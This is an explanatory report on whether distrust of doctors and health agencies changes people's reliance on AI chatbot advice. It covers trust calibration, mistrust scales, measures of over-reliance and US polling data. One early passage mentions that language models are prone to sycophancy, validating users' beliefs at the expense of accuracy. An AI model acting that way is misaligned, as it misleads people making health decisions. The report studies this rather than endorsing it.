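# How distrust of human institutions affects reliance on AI advisors

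## The question and the terms it needs

An AI advisor is an AI system that a person consults before making a decision. Today it is usually a chatbot built on a large language model. Some people who consult one have little trust in the doctors, officials or experts who would otherwise have advised them. Institutional distrust is the expectation that an organisation or profession is incompetent, dishonest or acting against one's interests. Researchers have recently begun to study whether this distrust changes what people do with AI advice, and most of the evidence so far concerns health.

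A man in his late fifties believes that doctors order tests mainly to earn money. One evening he feels pressure in his chest. He thinks it is heartburn, but he describes it to a chatbot, which advises him to go to an emergency department at once.

He may go, even though he would have ignored the same advice from a doctor on the telephone, because a machine earns nothing from his visit. This is substitution, in which distrust of a human source raises reliance on AI. He may instead stay at home because he thinks the chatbot was trained on the work of the profession he distrusts, or that the company behind it has interests of its own. This is spillover, in which distrust of the institution also lowers trust in the AI. Or he may mention the spicy dinner he ate, ask whether it could be reflux, open a second chatbot, and stop when one of them agrees with him. This is shopping for agreement, which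 means choosing, switching or re-prompting models until one supports a belief already held.

How much an observer can learn from him depends on the chatbot's answer. If it had suggested heartburn, he would have stayed at home under both substitution and shopping. Because it contradicted him, substitution and shopping predict different behavior, but staying at home is still ambiguous. People discount advice from almost anyone, so a man who stays at home after one question may simply prefer his own opinion, whatever he thinks of doctors. Distrust may also push different people in opposite directions. If half of a sample substituted and the other half spilled over to the same degree, the average effect would be zero, and a researcher who reported only the average would miss both effects.

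Someone looking for an AI advisor that agrees with him may find one quickly. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, reports a warning from a United Nations scientific panel that highly agreeable systems can validate a user's beliefs whether or not they are accurate. How much people want agreement is less clear. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 adults three AI advisors for everyday moral dilemmas. Participants picked the advisor that argued from their own values but recommended the decision opposite to the one those values favoured in 40% of choices, more often than they picked either alternative. The study did not recruit people for their distrust, and no medical test can settle a moral dilemma, so the result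 does not carry over directly to chest pain or vaccines. But it suggests that people looking for an agreeable advisor may care more about shared values than about a shared conclusion.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an advisor's advice, whatever one feels about the advisor. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to be vulnerable to an advisor's errors or motives. Researchers studying machinery have long made this distinction. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed work on autopilots, navigation systems and factory controllers, and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They argued that trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator who trusts a system may still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or the effort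 outweighs the benefit.

People seeking advice also don't always rely on the sources they trust most. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students regarded their instructors and teaching assistants as highly credible but avoided asking them for fear of appearing incompetent. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 67% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on health matters, though trust in experts was higher. The respondents came from an online research panel and were probably more familiar with chatbots than the average Briton. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough and can reach at once over one they trust more but can't easily reach. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at night may therefore still trust doctors,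 so chatbot use alone is not a sign of substitution.

Whether reliance helps depends on how good the advisor is. Lee and See describe calibration as the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted their automated navigation system. They failed to intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed distrust when they rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

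Lee and See add two refinements that matter for chatbots, which can be reliable on one topic and poor on another. Trust should have resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. It should also have functional specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions of a machine instead of the whole machine. Calibrated trust in an AI advisor therefore rises and falls with how often the advisor is right on the kind of question asked. Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that is lower than the machine's capabilities warrant. The term "institutional distrust" does not imply that the distrust is mistaken, since a person who expects an agency to mislead the public may be correct.

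Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice when one's own judgement, or another available source, was right. Under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice when one's own judgement was wrong. If the man in the example is having a heart attack and stays at home against the chatbot's advice, he has under-relied. If the chatbot had agreed with him that it was heartburn, comparing its advice with his unaided judgement would show no over-reliance, because both were wrong. The over-reliance would show only in a comparison with the doctor he could have called. For people who distrust doctors, this comparison matters more, because the source they have given up may be the one that was right.

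A suspicious temperament protects people from such errors less than one might expect. In the research that Lee and See review, people who were generally inclined to trust were no more gullible than others, and they predicted other people's trustworthiness better than low-trust people did. In one experiment, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%. These findings concern personality and older machinery, and they may not hold for someone whose distrust comes from having been badly treated in a hospital.

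### Aversion and appreciation

Even before chatbots, psychologists had opposite expectations about how people treat advice from machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast real outcomes, such as the later success of business school applicants, and then to choose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. Some participants first watched both make forecasts. The model made smaller errors for 83% of them, but as a group they were among the least likely to choose it. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human, even when the human made larger mistakes.

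In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the reverse. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the same estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate, others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. This share is called the weight of advice. When Logg and colleagues asked active researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, the researchers expected aversion to the algorithm.

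The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues showed what happens after people see an algorithm err. In their control conditions, where participants had seen no forecasts, the model was the more popular choice. Logg and colleagues point out that later authors cited the 2015 paper as evidence of a general aversion to algorithms, which it had never claimed. Algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, a situation closer to that of a man who has already decided he has heartburn. Experienced forecasters also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did.

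Neither paper settles how distrust of humans affects reliance on AI. The human forecaster in the first paper was the participant or an anonymous fellow participant, and the human advice in the weight-guessing task came from strangers in a past study. Participants had no reason to suspect these people of lying or of being paid by an interested party. Both papers also estimate an average difference in reliance between two kinds of advisor, whereas substitution and spillover are claims about how reliance on AI changes as distrust of the human source grows. An average weight of 0.45 is compatible with reliance that rises, falls or stays the same as distrust grows.

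Even if the gap between reliance on AI and reliance on human advisors widens with distrust, distrust may not have increased reliance on AI. Suppose trusting patients give a doctor's advice a weight of 0.40 and a chatbot's 0.30, while distrustful patients give the doctor's 0.10 and the chatbot's 0.30. Trusting patients favour the doctor and distrustful patients favour the chatbot, but distrust has lowered reliance on the doctor without raising reliance on the chatbot.

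### The belief that machines have no agenda

Substitution requires that people have some reason not to distrust the chatbot as they distrust the doctor. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar called this reason the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that a machine is neutral and precise and has no motives of its own. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim later used the idea to study when people trust computers more than humans with personal information.

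This belief affects purpose, one of three grounds for trust that Lee and See distinguish. The other two are performance (what the machine does and how reliably) and process (how it works). Purpose covers why the machine's designers built it and whether it is well disposed towards the user. It also includes whether a source has a motive to lie. The man with chest pain thinks doctors are greedy, so his complaint is about purpose, and a machine that seems to have no motives gives him no such reason for distrust. If he thought doctors were incompetent instead, neutrality alone would not make the machine an improvement. He would also have to believe that it knew more medicine than they do.

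*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) calls substitution "deferred trust" and describes reliance shifting from distrusted people to AI that seems more neutral, consistent or competent. Only neutrality concerns motives, so finding substitution does not establish the machine heuristic. Participants may just think the AI is better informed. The "AI" label may also matter by itself. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people can perceive "AI" as exceptionally objective and expert, and the mere presence of an explanation may raise trust even when its content is random.

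The heuristic is a weak foundation because chatbots are built by companies, which have agendas. Lee and See note that people's judgement of a machine's purpose often depends on whether they have been told the designer's intent. A user who starts to think about the developer's commercial interests has a purpose to distrust, and substitution could then turn into spillover even if the chatbot's answers stay the same. Suspicion of commercial motives is common. In April 2026, KFF found that most of the US public did not trust food, agriculture and pharmaceutical companies to act in the public's interest.

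### Current trust in doctors, agencies and politicians

People trust some institutions and people more than others, so "distrust of institutions" is not a single attitude. Lee and See found no reliable relationship in the literature between general trust, in human nature and institutions, and trust in specific persons. Recent US polls suggest the same unevenness. The figures below come from KFF; the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania; the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, in *One Year In* (2026); and Gallup, as reported by Adkins (2026) in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*. Annenberg also ran the February survey reported in *Stark Divide* (2026). The CDC is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency.

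| Whom the question named | What respondents expressed | Share | Poll (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own healthcare provider | Confidence in its public health information | 87% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, August |
| Own doctor or provider | At least a fair amount of trust on health information | 86% | KFF, mid-year |
| Local public health agency | Trust in its health recommendations | 70% | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, March–April |
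| Career scientists at federal health agencies | Confidence | 67% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February |
| State public health agency | Trust in its health recommendations | 66% | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, March–April |
| CDC | Confidence in its public health information | 61% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, August |
| CDC | At least a fair amount of trust on health information | 51% | KFF, mid-year |
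| CDC | Trust in its health recommendations | 50% | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, March–April |
| CDC | Performance "excellent" or "good" | 26% | Gallup, in Adkins, September |
| State government officials | At least a fair amount of trust on health information | 38% | KFF, mid-year |
| President Trump | At least a fair amount of trust on health information | 24% | KFF, mid-year |

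Trust in one's own doctor is high and has barely changed since 2024. Only 8% of the 1,904 adults in the Annenberg survey, about 150 people, lacked confidence in their own provider. If the distrust felt by the man with chest pain extends to his own doctor, a general population survey will include few people like him, and any estimate of how they treat AI advice will be imprecise. Trust in doctors is somewhat higher among White adults and college graduates, a difference that KFF's *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard* (2026) tentatively links to access to care.

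The level of trust measured for the CDC depends heavily on the question. Gallup asked how well the agency was doing its job, while the other pollsters asked whether people trusted its information or advice. A person can think an agency is badly run and still believe what it publishes about measles. The wording even changes which party views the CDC more favorably. In the KFF poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust it (58% to 49%), while in Gallup's poll, Republicans rated it more highly (32% to 20%). Researchers who used Gallup's question to identify distrustful people would therefore recruit a more Democratic group than if they used KFF's.

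Trust in agencies also differs from trust in the politicians above them. Two-thirds of Americans trust their state's public health agency, but fewer than four in ten trust their state government officials on health. Trust in politicians follows party lines. For health information, 64% of Republicans trust Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., compared with three in ten or fewer among Democrats and independents. But fewer than half of adults told KFF in April that they were confident the CDC or the Food and Drug Administration could act independently of political or commercial influence. Outside health, a poll that AP reported in *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues* (2026) found that majorities had little or no trust in federal information about elections, foreign affairs or the environment.

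The people who distrust a given agency change over time. In Gallup polls, positive ratings of the CDC among Republicans fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021, and have since partly recovered. Among Democrats, they fell from 65% in 2024 to 20% in 2026. An experiment that recruited people who distrust the CDC would have drawn heavily on Republicans in 2021. In September 2026, it would include many Democrats who had trusted the agency two years earlier. These two groups may respond differently to a chatbot's advice about a vaccine.

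## How to measure distrust, reliance and over-reliance

### Choosing a measure of distrust

Polls tend to measure trust with a single question. Researchers who study patients more often use a scale. People rate several statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher adds up or averages the ratings. Four scales matter most for research on AI advice, and they cover different reasons for distrust.

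The sample items in the table come from *The Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale*, *Pilot evaluation of the Health Organization and System Trustworthiness scale*, *Translation and Validation of the Korean Version* and *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, by Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026). Reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which is closer to 1 when people answer a scale's items more consistently. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70. The alpha for the Medical Mistrust Index comes from *Medical Mistrust*, a concept analysis.

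| Scale | Target | Sample item | Alpha | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale (12 items) | How doctors and health workers treat the respondent's ethnic group | "People of my ethnic group cannot trust doctors and healthcare workers" | 0.62 to 0.83 | Distrust unrelated to ethnicity |
| Medical Mistrust Index (7-item short form) | Healthcare organisations | "When healthcare organizations make mistakes, they usually cover it up" | 0.76 | Whether the person doubts motives or competence |
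| Health Care System Distrust Scale (revised, 9 items) | The health care system as a whole | "The Health Care System lies to make money" | 0.83 (values 0.73, competence 0.77) | Trust in the respondent's own doctor |
| Medical skepticism (4 items) | The need for professional care | "I understand my health better than most doctors do" | 0.71 | Suspicion of dishonesty or bad motives |

The man with chest pain, who thinks doctors order tests to make money, would score differently on each scale. Every item on the Group-Based scale mentions ethnicity, so he would probably score low unless he thought doctors exploited his ethnic group. The Medical Mistrust Index includes a statement about money, but it also covers privacy and mistakes, and the total doesn't show which of these bothers him. All seven of its statements express mistrust, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will also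 look mistrustful. The Health Care System Distrust Scale would score his distrust of the system's values, which covers honesty, motives and fairness, separately from his distrust of its competence, so he could score high on the first and low on the second.

*Prevalence and Predictors of Medical Mistrust* (Hall, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared the Group-Based scale with a 17-item version of the Index in 200 cancer patients in Philadelphia. Scores on the two scales correlated at only 0.53. On the Index, 14% of White patients and 32% of African American patients scored in the "unsure" or "high mistrust" range. On the Group-Based scale, about 10% of White patients and 49% of African American patients had moderate or high scores. Patients with less education scored higher on the Index but not on the Group-Based scale. A researcher who invited high scorers to an AI experiment would therefore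 get a different group depending on the scale. All the patients were receiving care, so the sample left out anyone whose mistrust keeps them away from hospitals.

The separate scores for values and competence help test the machine heuristic. If people turn to chatbots because machines seem to have no motives, their reliance should rise more with values distrust than with competence distrust. A total score could hide this difference. In *Differences in the Patterns of Health Care System Distrust*, people in the top quarter for values distrust were more likely to be Black (odds ratio 2.60, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 6.58), while competence distrust had no significant association with race.

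Medical skepticism is the hardest of the four to interpret. Besides the item in the table, its items are that home remedies often work better than prescribed ones, that the respondent can overcome most illnesses without professional help, and that their own behaviour determines how soon they recover. Landrum and colleagues acknowledge that these items reflect both doubt about medicine and confidence in handling illness oneself. A healthy person who likes her doctor but rarely needs one could therefore agree with most of them, while a patient who feels helpless after a misdiagnosis could disagree with all of them despite trusting no doctor.

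Distrust and self-confidence could produce the same result. If skeptics rate an AI more favourably than a nurse, as they could in Landrum and colleagues' experiment, they may suspect nurses of bad motives, or they may like an advisor that leaves them in charge. Self-confidence could also hide an effect of distrust, since people who are sure of their own judgement tend to discount advice from any source. Researchers can separate the two by measuring distrust with the values items and confidence in managing one's health with a separate scale, then including both scores in the same analysis.

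Short scales also make effects look smaller than they are. *The Effects of Website Traits and Medical Skepticism* used three skepticism items with an alpha of 0.62, and earlier studies reported 0.63 and 0.69. Random error in a score reduces its correlation with other measures, multiplying it by the square root of the score's reliability. With an alpha of 0.62, a true correlation of 0.30 between skepticism and reliance would appear as about 0.24 even if reliance were measured perfectly, and a small study could easily miss it.

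Reliability changes with the population too. In *Black parents' views and understanding of prenatal genetic testing*, the Group-Based scale had an alpha of 0.83 among Black parents in the UK, but the items about lack of support had an alpha of only 0.49. Among the Black adults in *The potential mediating role of depression on medical mistrust*, the whole scale had an alpha of 0.62, and the positively and negatively worded items formed separate groups. Researchers should therefore report the alpha for their own sample instead of citing the one from the original paper.

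Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even when the scale has the same name. *Pilot evaluation* scored the Medical Mistrust Index from 1 to 4, Hall and colleagues from 0 to 10, and *Web-Based Health Information–Seeking Methods and Time Since Provider Engagement* from 0 to 28. *Predictors of Medical Mistrust Among Surrogate Decision-Makers of Patients in the ICU* reports that a newer six-item scale, the Medical Mistrust Multiformat Scale, agrees better with related measures than the Index does. But the newer scale has no cutoff between low and high mistrust, so a "high-mistrust group" may be just the upper half of one sample.

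These scales don't measure distrust of government or employers, though researchers can adapt them. *The group-based law enforcement mistrust scale* applies the Group-Based scale to the police. It also describes an earlier study of first- and second-generation immigrants that found a difference in mistrust between groups when it used a questionnaire with several items, but not when it used a single question.

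### Choosing a measure of reliance

Reliance is a behaviour, so a good measure records what people do with advice. The common measures, from least to most direct, are stated trust, ratings of advice given to a fictional patient, choice between advisors, weight of advice, and real behaviour.

Stated trust is a weak guide to behaviour, and self-reported reliance on an AI is not much better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Trust can also stay nearly the same while behaviour changes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. When the AI's advice came with explanations, participants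 adopted more of its correct answers, but their average trust was almost identical (4.40 out of 7, against 4.45 without explanations).

Ratings of the advice given to a fictional patient, for example whether the patient should follow it, are a little closer to reliance because they concern a specific recommendation. But the rater risks nothing. Someone may well think a stranger with chest pain should go to hospital and still stay at home with the same symptoms.

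Asking people to choose between advisors measures behaviour and is the natural way to study shopping for agreement. It shows whom people would consult, but not whether they would follow the advice. The result also depends on the advisor's role and on whether people can refuse all the options. In the moral-dilemma study by Park and colleagues, participants could reject every advisor, and did so in 12% of choices when considering whom to consult and in 38% when the advisor would act on their behalf.

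Weight of advice is an even closer measure of reliance, because it compares a person's answers before and after the advice. Researchers borrowed this design, called the judge-advisor framework, from studies of human advice (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). Suppose a woman guesses that 40 in 100 people get a fever after a certain vaccine. A chatbot tells her the figure is 10, and she changes her estimate to 25. Her weight of advice is (25 − 40) / (10 − 40) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the chatbot's figure. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the chatbot and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

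The weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves, can mislead when distrustful people start further from the advice. Suppose the advice is 10. A woman first guesses 40 and changes her estimate to 25, while a man who distrusts vaccines guesses 70 and changes his to 50. He has moved 20 points and she has moved only 15, but his weight is 0.33 and hers is 0.5. Papers should also report the first estimates, because the weights alone would make him look less responsive. The weight is undefined when someone's first estimate equals the advice, so researchers have to drop those cases, and they may drop more of them from the trusting group. The weight also does not reflect accuracy, since the woman's is 0.5 whether the true figure is 10 or 40.

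For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often use the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Others use the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, found each measure in eight studies. The agreement fraction is the weaker measure because it counts answers from people who already agreed with the AI and had no need to rely on it.

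Real behaviour is the most direct measure. A researcher could record whether the man with chest pain goes to the emergency department. But he may stay at home because he has no car or can't afford the bill, and the researcher may not know what he intended to do before he asked the chatbot. Laboratory studies avoid these problems but have much lower stakes. For example, Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer. Of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

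### Separating over-reliance from high reliance

Frequently following an AI's advice is a good strategy if the AI is usually right. So to identify over-reliance, a researcher needs to know the correct answer to each question and what the person thought before seeing the advice.

Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies counted any wrong final answer that matched wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person's first answer was. If the man with chest pain already believed he had heartburn and the chatbot agreed, he would count as over-relying on it, even though it hadn't changed his mind.

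Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. They calculate two rates from the cases that remain:

- Relative AI reliance is the number of times people switched to the AI's correct answer, divided by all the cases in which the AI was right and they were initially wrong.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of times people kept their own correct answer, divided by all the cases in which they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

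Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both. Low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance.

In the hotel-review experiment, 199 participants each judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Without explanations, participants adopted the AI's correct answer in 30% of the cases where they had first been wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 72% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Their main problem was therefore under-reliance. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, the rates were 39% and 69%. The rise was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall was not statistically significant. Final accuracy was 54% without explanations and 56% with them, which alone would have shown little about the under-reliance or how explanations affected it.

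An intervention can also improve one rate and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice than explanations based only on features did. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. Combining the two rates into one score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but there was no evidence that they helped people distinguish good advice from bad. Participants overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them.

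An invented example shows how over-reliance and good results can occur together. A group of distrustful users and a group of trusting users answer yes-or-no health questions, see an AI's answers, and then answer again. Each group disagrees with the AI 60 times. The AI is right in 40 of these cases and the users in 20.

| | Distrustful users | Trusting users |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 36 of 40 (0.90) | 28 of 40 (0.70) |
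| Kept their answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 14 of 20 (0.70) |
| AI errors adopted | 12 | 6 |
| Correct final answers | 44 of 60 | 42 of 60 |

The distrustful users over-rely more, since they adopt twice as many of the AI's errors. They still get more answers right, because they follow the AI more often and it is right in two-thirds of the disagreements. If *p* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, distrustful users get 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) of the answers right, while trusting users get 0.7 of them right whatever *p* is. The groups do equally well when *p* is 0.6, and trusting users do better when it is lower. If the AI were right in only 20 of the 60 cases, distrustful users would get 34 right and trusting users would still get 42.

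Which group does better also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The distrustful users adopt 12 errors and miss 4 corrections, while the trusting users adopt 6 errors and miss 12 corrections. If an adopted error does over a third more harm than a missed correction, the trusting users suffer less harm overall, despite having fewer correct answers.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use statistical decision theory to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Someone over-relies if they follow the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would. They divide the performance people lose relative to this ideal into two parts: reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

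In the invented example, an ideal decision-maker, who could always tell who was right, would follow the AI 40 times. The distrustful users followed it 48 times, so they over-relied, and the trusting users followed it 34 times, so they under-relied. Someone who followed the AI 48 times but chose the cases as well as possible would get 52 answers right. The distrustful users got 44 right, so eight of their 16 mistakes came from following the AI too often and eight from following it in the wrong cases. By the same calculation, the trusting users made six mistakes by following it too rarely and 12 by choosing the wrong cases, so they would gain more from learning to recognise good advice than from following the AI more often.

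No real user can always tell whether they or the AI is right, so the true benchmark is lower and researchers have to estimate it. They also need to distinguish following an AI too often from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

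### What the AI is compared with

All of these measures compare AI advice with a person's own first answer. Outside the laboratory, a person without the AI might have called a doctor, asked a relative, searched the web or done nothing. Whether the AI helps depends on which of these it replaces.

The distrustful users in the example would have got 20 of the 60 questions right without advice, and they got 44 right with the AI. A doctor who was right on 54 questions would help them more than the AI only if they followed the doctor's advice often enough. Suppose the doctor is right on 36 of the 40 questions they would have got wrong alone and on 18 of the 20 they would have got right. If they accepted the doctor's opinion in only half the cases where it contradicted their own, they would correct 18 mistakes and give up one correct answer, finishing with 37 right, seven fewer than with the AI.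 If they always followed the doctor, they would get 54 right, ten more than with the AI.

A researcher therefore needs to know where people would otherwise get advice and whether they would act on it. The alternative to the AI may be no care at all. Landrum and colleagues cite earlier research linking medical skepticism to lacking insurance or a regular doctor and to delaying or avoiding visits. *Web-Based Health Information–Seeking Methods* asked people how long it had been since they last talked to a health professional, and an AI study could include the same question. A stronger design would ask people where they normally go for advice, then randomly assign them to that source or to the AI, and judge their final decisions against the same correct answers.

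This design would also catch a case that Schemmer and colleagues' two rates leave out, in which the man and the chatbot agree on heartburn but a doctor would have recognised a heart attack.

### Common errors in published studies

Authors sometimes report an attitude as if it were a behaviour. They may write in the abstract that distrustful people "rely on" or "follow" AI, but describe only ratings of trust or credibility in the methods section. Readers can check whether participants made a decision of their own after seeing the advice. If they didn't, the study did not measure reliance, though it may still be informative about attitudes.

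Another error is to measure distrust after people have seen the AI's advice. Landrum and colleagues measured skepticism after participants had rated all the advice. Someone who finds a nurse's advice unconvincing may then express more doubt about doctors. The data would show a link between skepticism and low ratings of the nurse, even if the person had no such doubts beforehand. The procedure section usually gives the order of the questions. If participants were randomly assigned to advisors, readers can also compare the average distrust score in each group. A clear difference suggests that the advice changed the answers, although similar averages don't rule this out. Measuring distrust immediately before the advice may make people think about their distrust as they read it, so a separate survey some days earlier is better.

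Some studies have no benchmark for accuracy, either because all the advice is correct or because the question has no correct answer. If all the advice is correct, the study can detect under-reliance but not over-reliance, even if over-reliance is in its title. A typical sign is a single figure for reliance with no mention of how often the AI was wrong.

Even studies with a benchmark may have too few useful cases. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong about eight of each participant's 16 reviews. Participants were right on their own only slightly more than half the time, so over-reliance could be measured in only roughly four cases per person, those where the participant was right and the AI was wrong. If a researcher then splits the sample into distrustful and trusting people, the estimate for each group may be very imprecise. The paper should therefore report how many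 cases each group's rate is based on.

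## What polls show about who asks AI for health advice and why

In polls from late 2025 and 2026, roughly a quarter to a third of US adults said they had asked AI for health advice. Polls can't measure over-reliance, but they include people who are rarely recruited for experiments, and they record the reasons people give for using AI. If many people turn to AI because they distrust doctors, their answers should show some sign of it.

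KFF (2026) interviewed 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March. In the previous year, 32% had used AI for information or advice about their physical or mental health, while 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The West Health–Gallup Center on Healthcare in America polled over 5,500 adults in late 2025, and about a quarter had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days (Swenson and Sanders, 2026, *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*).

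These figures depend on how the question is asked, even though they look consistent. In May 2026, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults how often they used AI tools to find health information, and 41% answered "never". That leaves 59% who use AI at least occasionally, nearly twice the share in KFF's poll three months earlier. Use is growing (20% now ask AI at least weekly, up from 13% in June 2024), but it can't have nearly doubled in three months. The May question offered "occasionally" as an answer, which fits people who have tried a chatbot once or twice, while the earlier question asked about the past year. A researcher comparing "AI users" with "non-users" would group people differently depending on which question was used.

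### The reasons users give

The table compares the main reasons in the three polls. KFF's figures are the shares of AI health users who called each one a "major reason". Kikuchi and colleagues report shares of all adults, so the table shows their figures divided by 34%, which gives approximate shares of chatbot health users. A dash means the pollster published no comparable figure.

| Reason | KFF, February–March 2026 | West Health–Gallup, late 2025 | Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 |
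|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65% | About 70% | About 82% |
| Cost | 19% (could not afford a provider) | About 30% (did not want to pay for a visit) | About 65% (information at little or no cost) |
| Privacy | 36% (more comfortable looking things up privately) | About 20% (too embarrassed to talk to a person) | About 53% (uncomfortable talking about the subject) |
| Access | 18% (no regular provider, or no appointment) | About 40% (wanted help outside business hours) | – |
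| AI as reliable as a provider | 18% | – | – |
| Felt ignored or dismissed by a provider | – | 21% | – |

Speed is the most common reason in all three polls. The share citing cost ranges from 19% to 65%, mostly because the pollsters asked about different things. A wealthy person with an excellent doctor may still like that a chatbot is free, and would therefore say yes to Pew's question but not to KFF's. Kikuchi and colleagues found that people who use chatbots for health were more likely to be upper-income adults and college graduates, much like chatbot users in general.

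For some people, though, AI does fill a gap in care. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% told KFF that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason they used AI for health advice. Among users under 30, 38% named the lack of a regular provider or an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. KFF's sample included only 458 AI health users, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points, so these subgroup figures are rough.

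The belief that AI is as reliable as a provider is easy to misreport. Only 18% of users called it a major reason for asking AI for health advice, and another 47% called it a minor one. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* adds these together to report that 65% felt AI was as reliable as a provider, and suggests that AI may be replacing professional care. But this belief doesn't by itself point to distrust, because people who hold it may think highly of both AI and doctors, and the question doesn't measure their opinion of doctors.

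### Whether pollsters asked about distrust

None of the reasons offered in these polls is distrust of doctors. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the eight purposes for using chatbots that people could choose from. Five are finding the cause of symptoms, understanding lab results, deciding whether to see a doctor, learning about treatments and learning more about a diagnosis. The other three are getting information quickly, getting it cheaply, and getting it on a subject they were uncomfortable talking about. The distrustful man with chest pain and a neighbour who likes her doctor but feels ill on a Sunday would both say yes to symptoms, speed and deciding whether to see a doctor.

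The West Health–Gallup item about feeling ignored or dismissed by a provider is the best sign in the polls that some people go to AI because of how doctors have treated them. About a quarter of adults were recent users, and 21% of those users reported this, which amounts to roughly 5% of all adults. Being dismissed is a plausible cause of distrust, but a patient whom one doctor brushed off may still trust the profession and simply want a second opinion. The figure also has no comparison group. If 21% of people who never ask AI have felt dismissed too, the experience may have little to do with who uses AI.

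In the same poll, 14% of recent users said they had skipped a visit to a provider because of AI advice. Polls rarely include such reports of reliance, but this one is evidence of over-reliance only if some of these people needed the visit. KFF's figures on follow-up are even harder to interpret. About four in ten people who had used AI for physical health did not see a doctor afterwards, but many may not have needed to.

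Many people who use AI for health information don't trust it. In the West Health–Gallup poll, about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information, 34% distrusted it, and 33% did neither. KFF found that 69% of people who used AI for physical health trusted it at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. Gallup's neutral option probably explains part of the difference. Swenson and Sanders interviewed an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks chatbots whether an ailment is worth taking time off for. She cited lack of time rather than suspicion of doctors.

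### Separating distrust from cost and access

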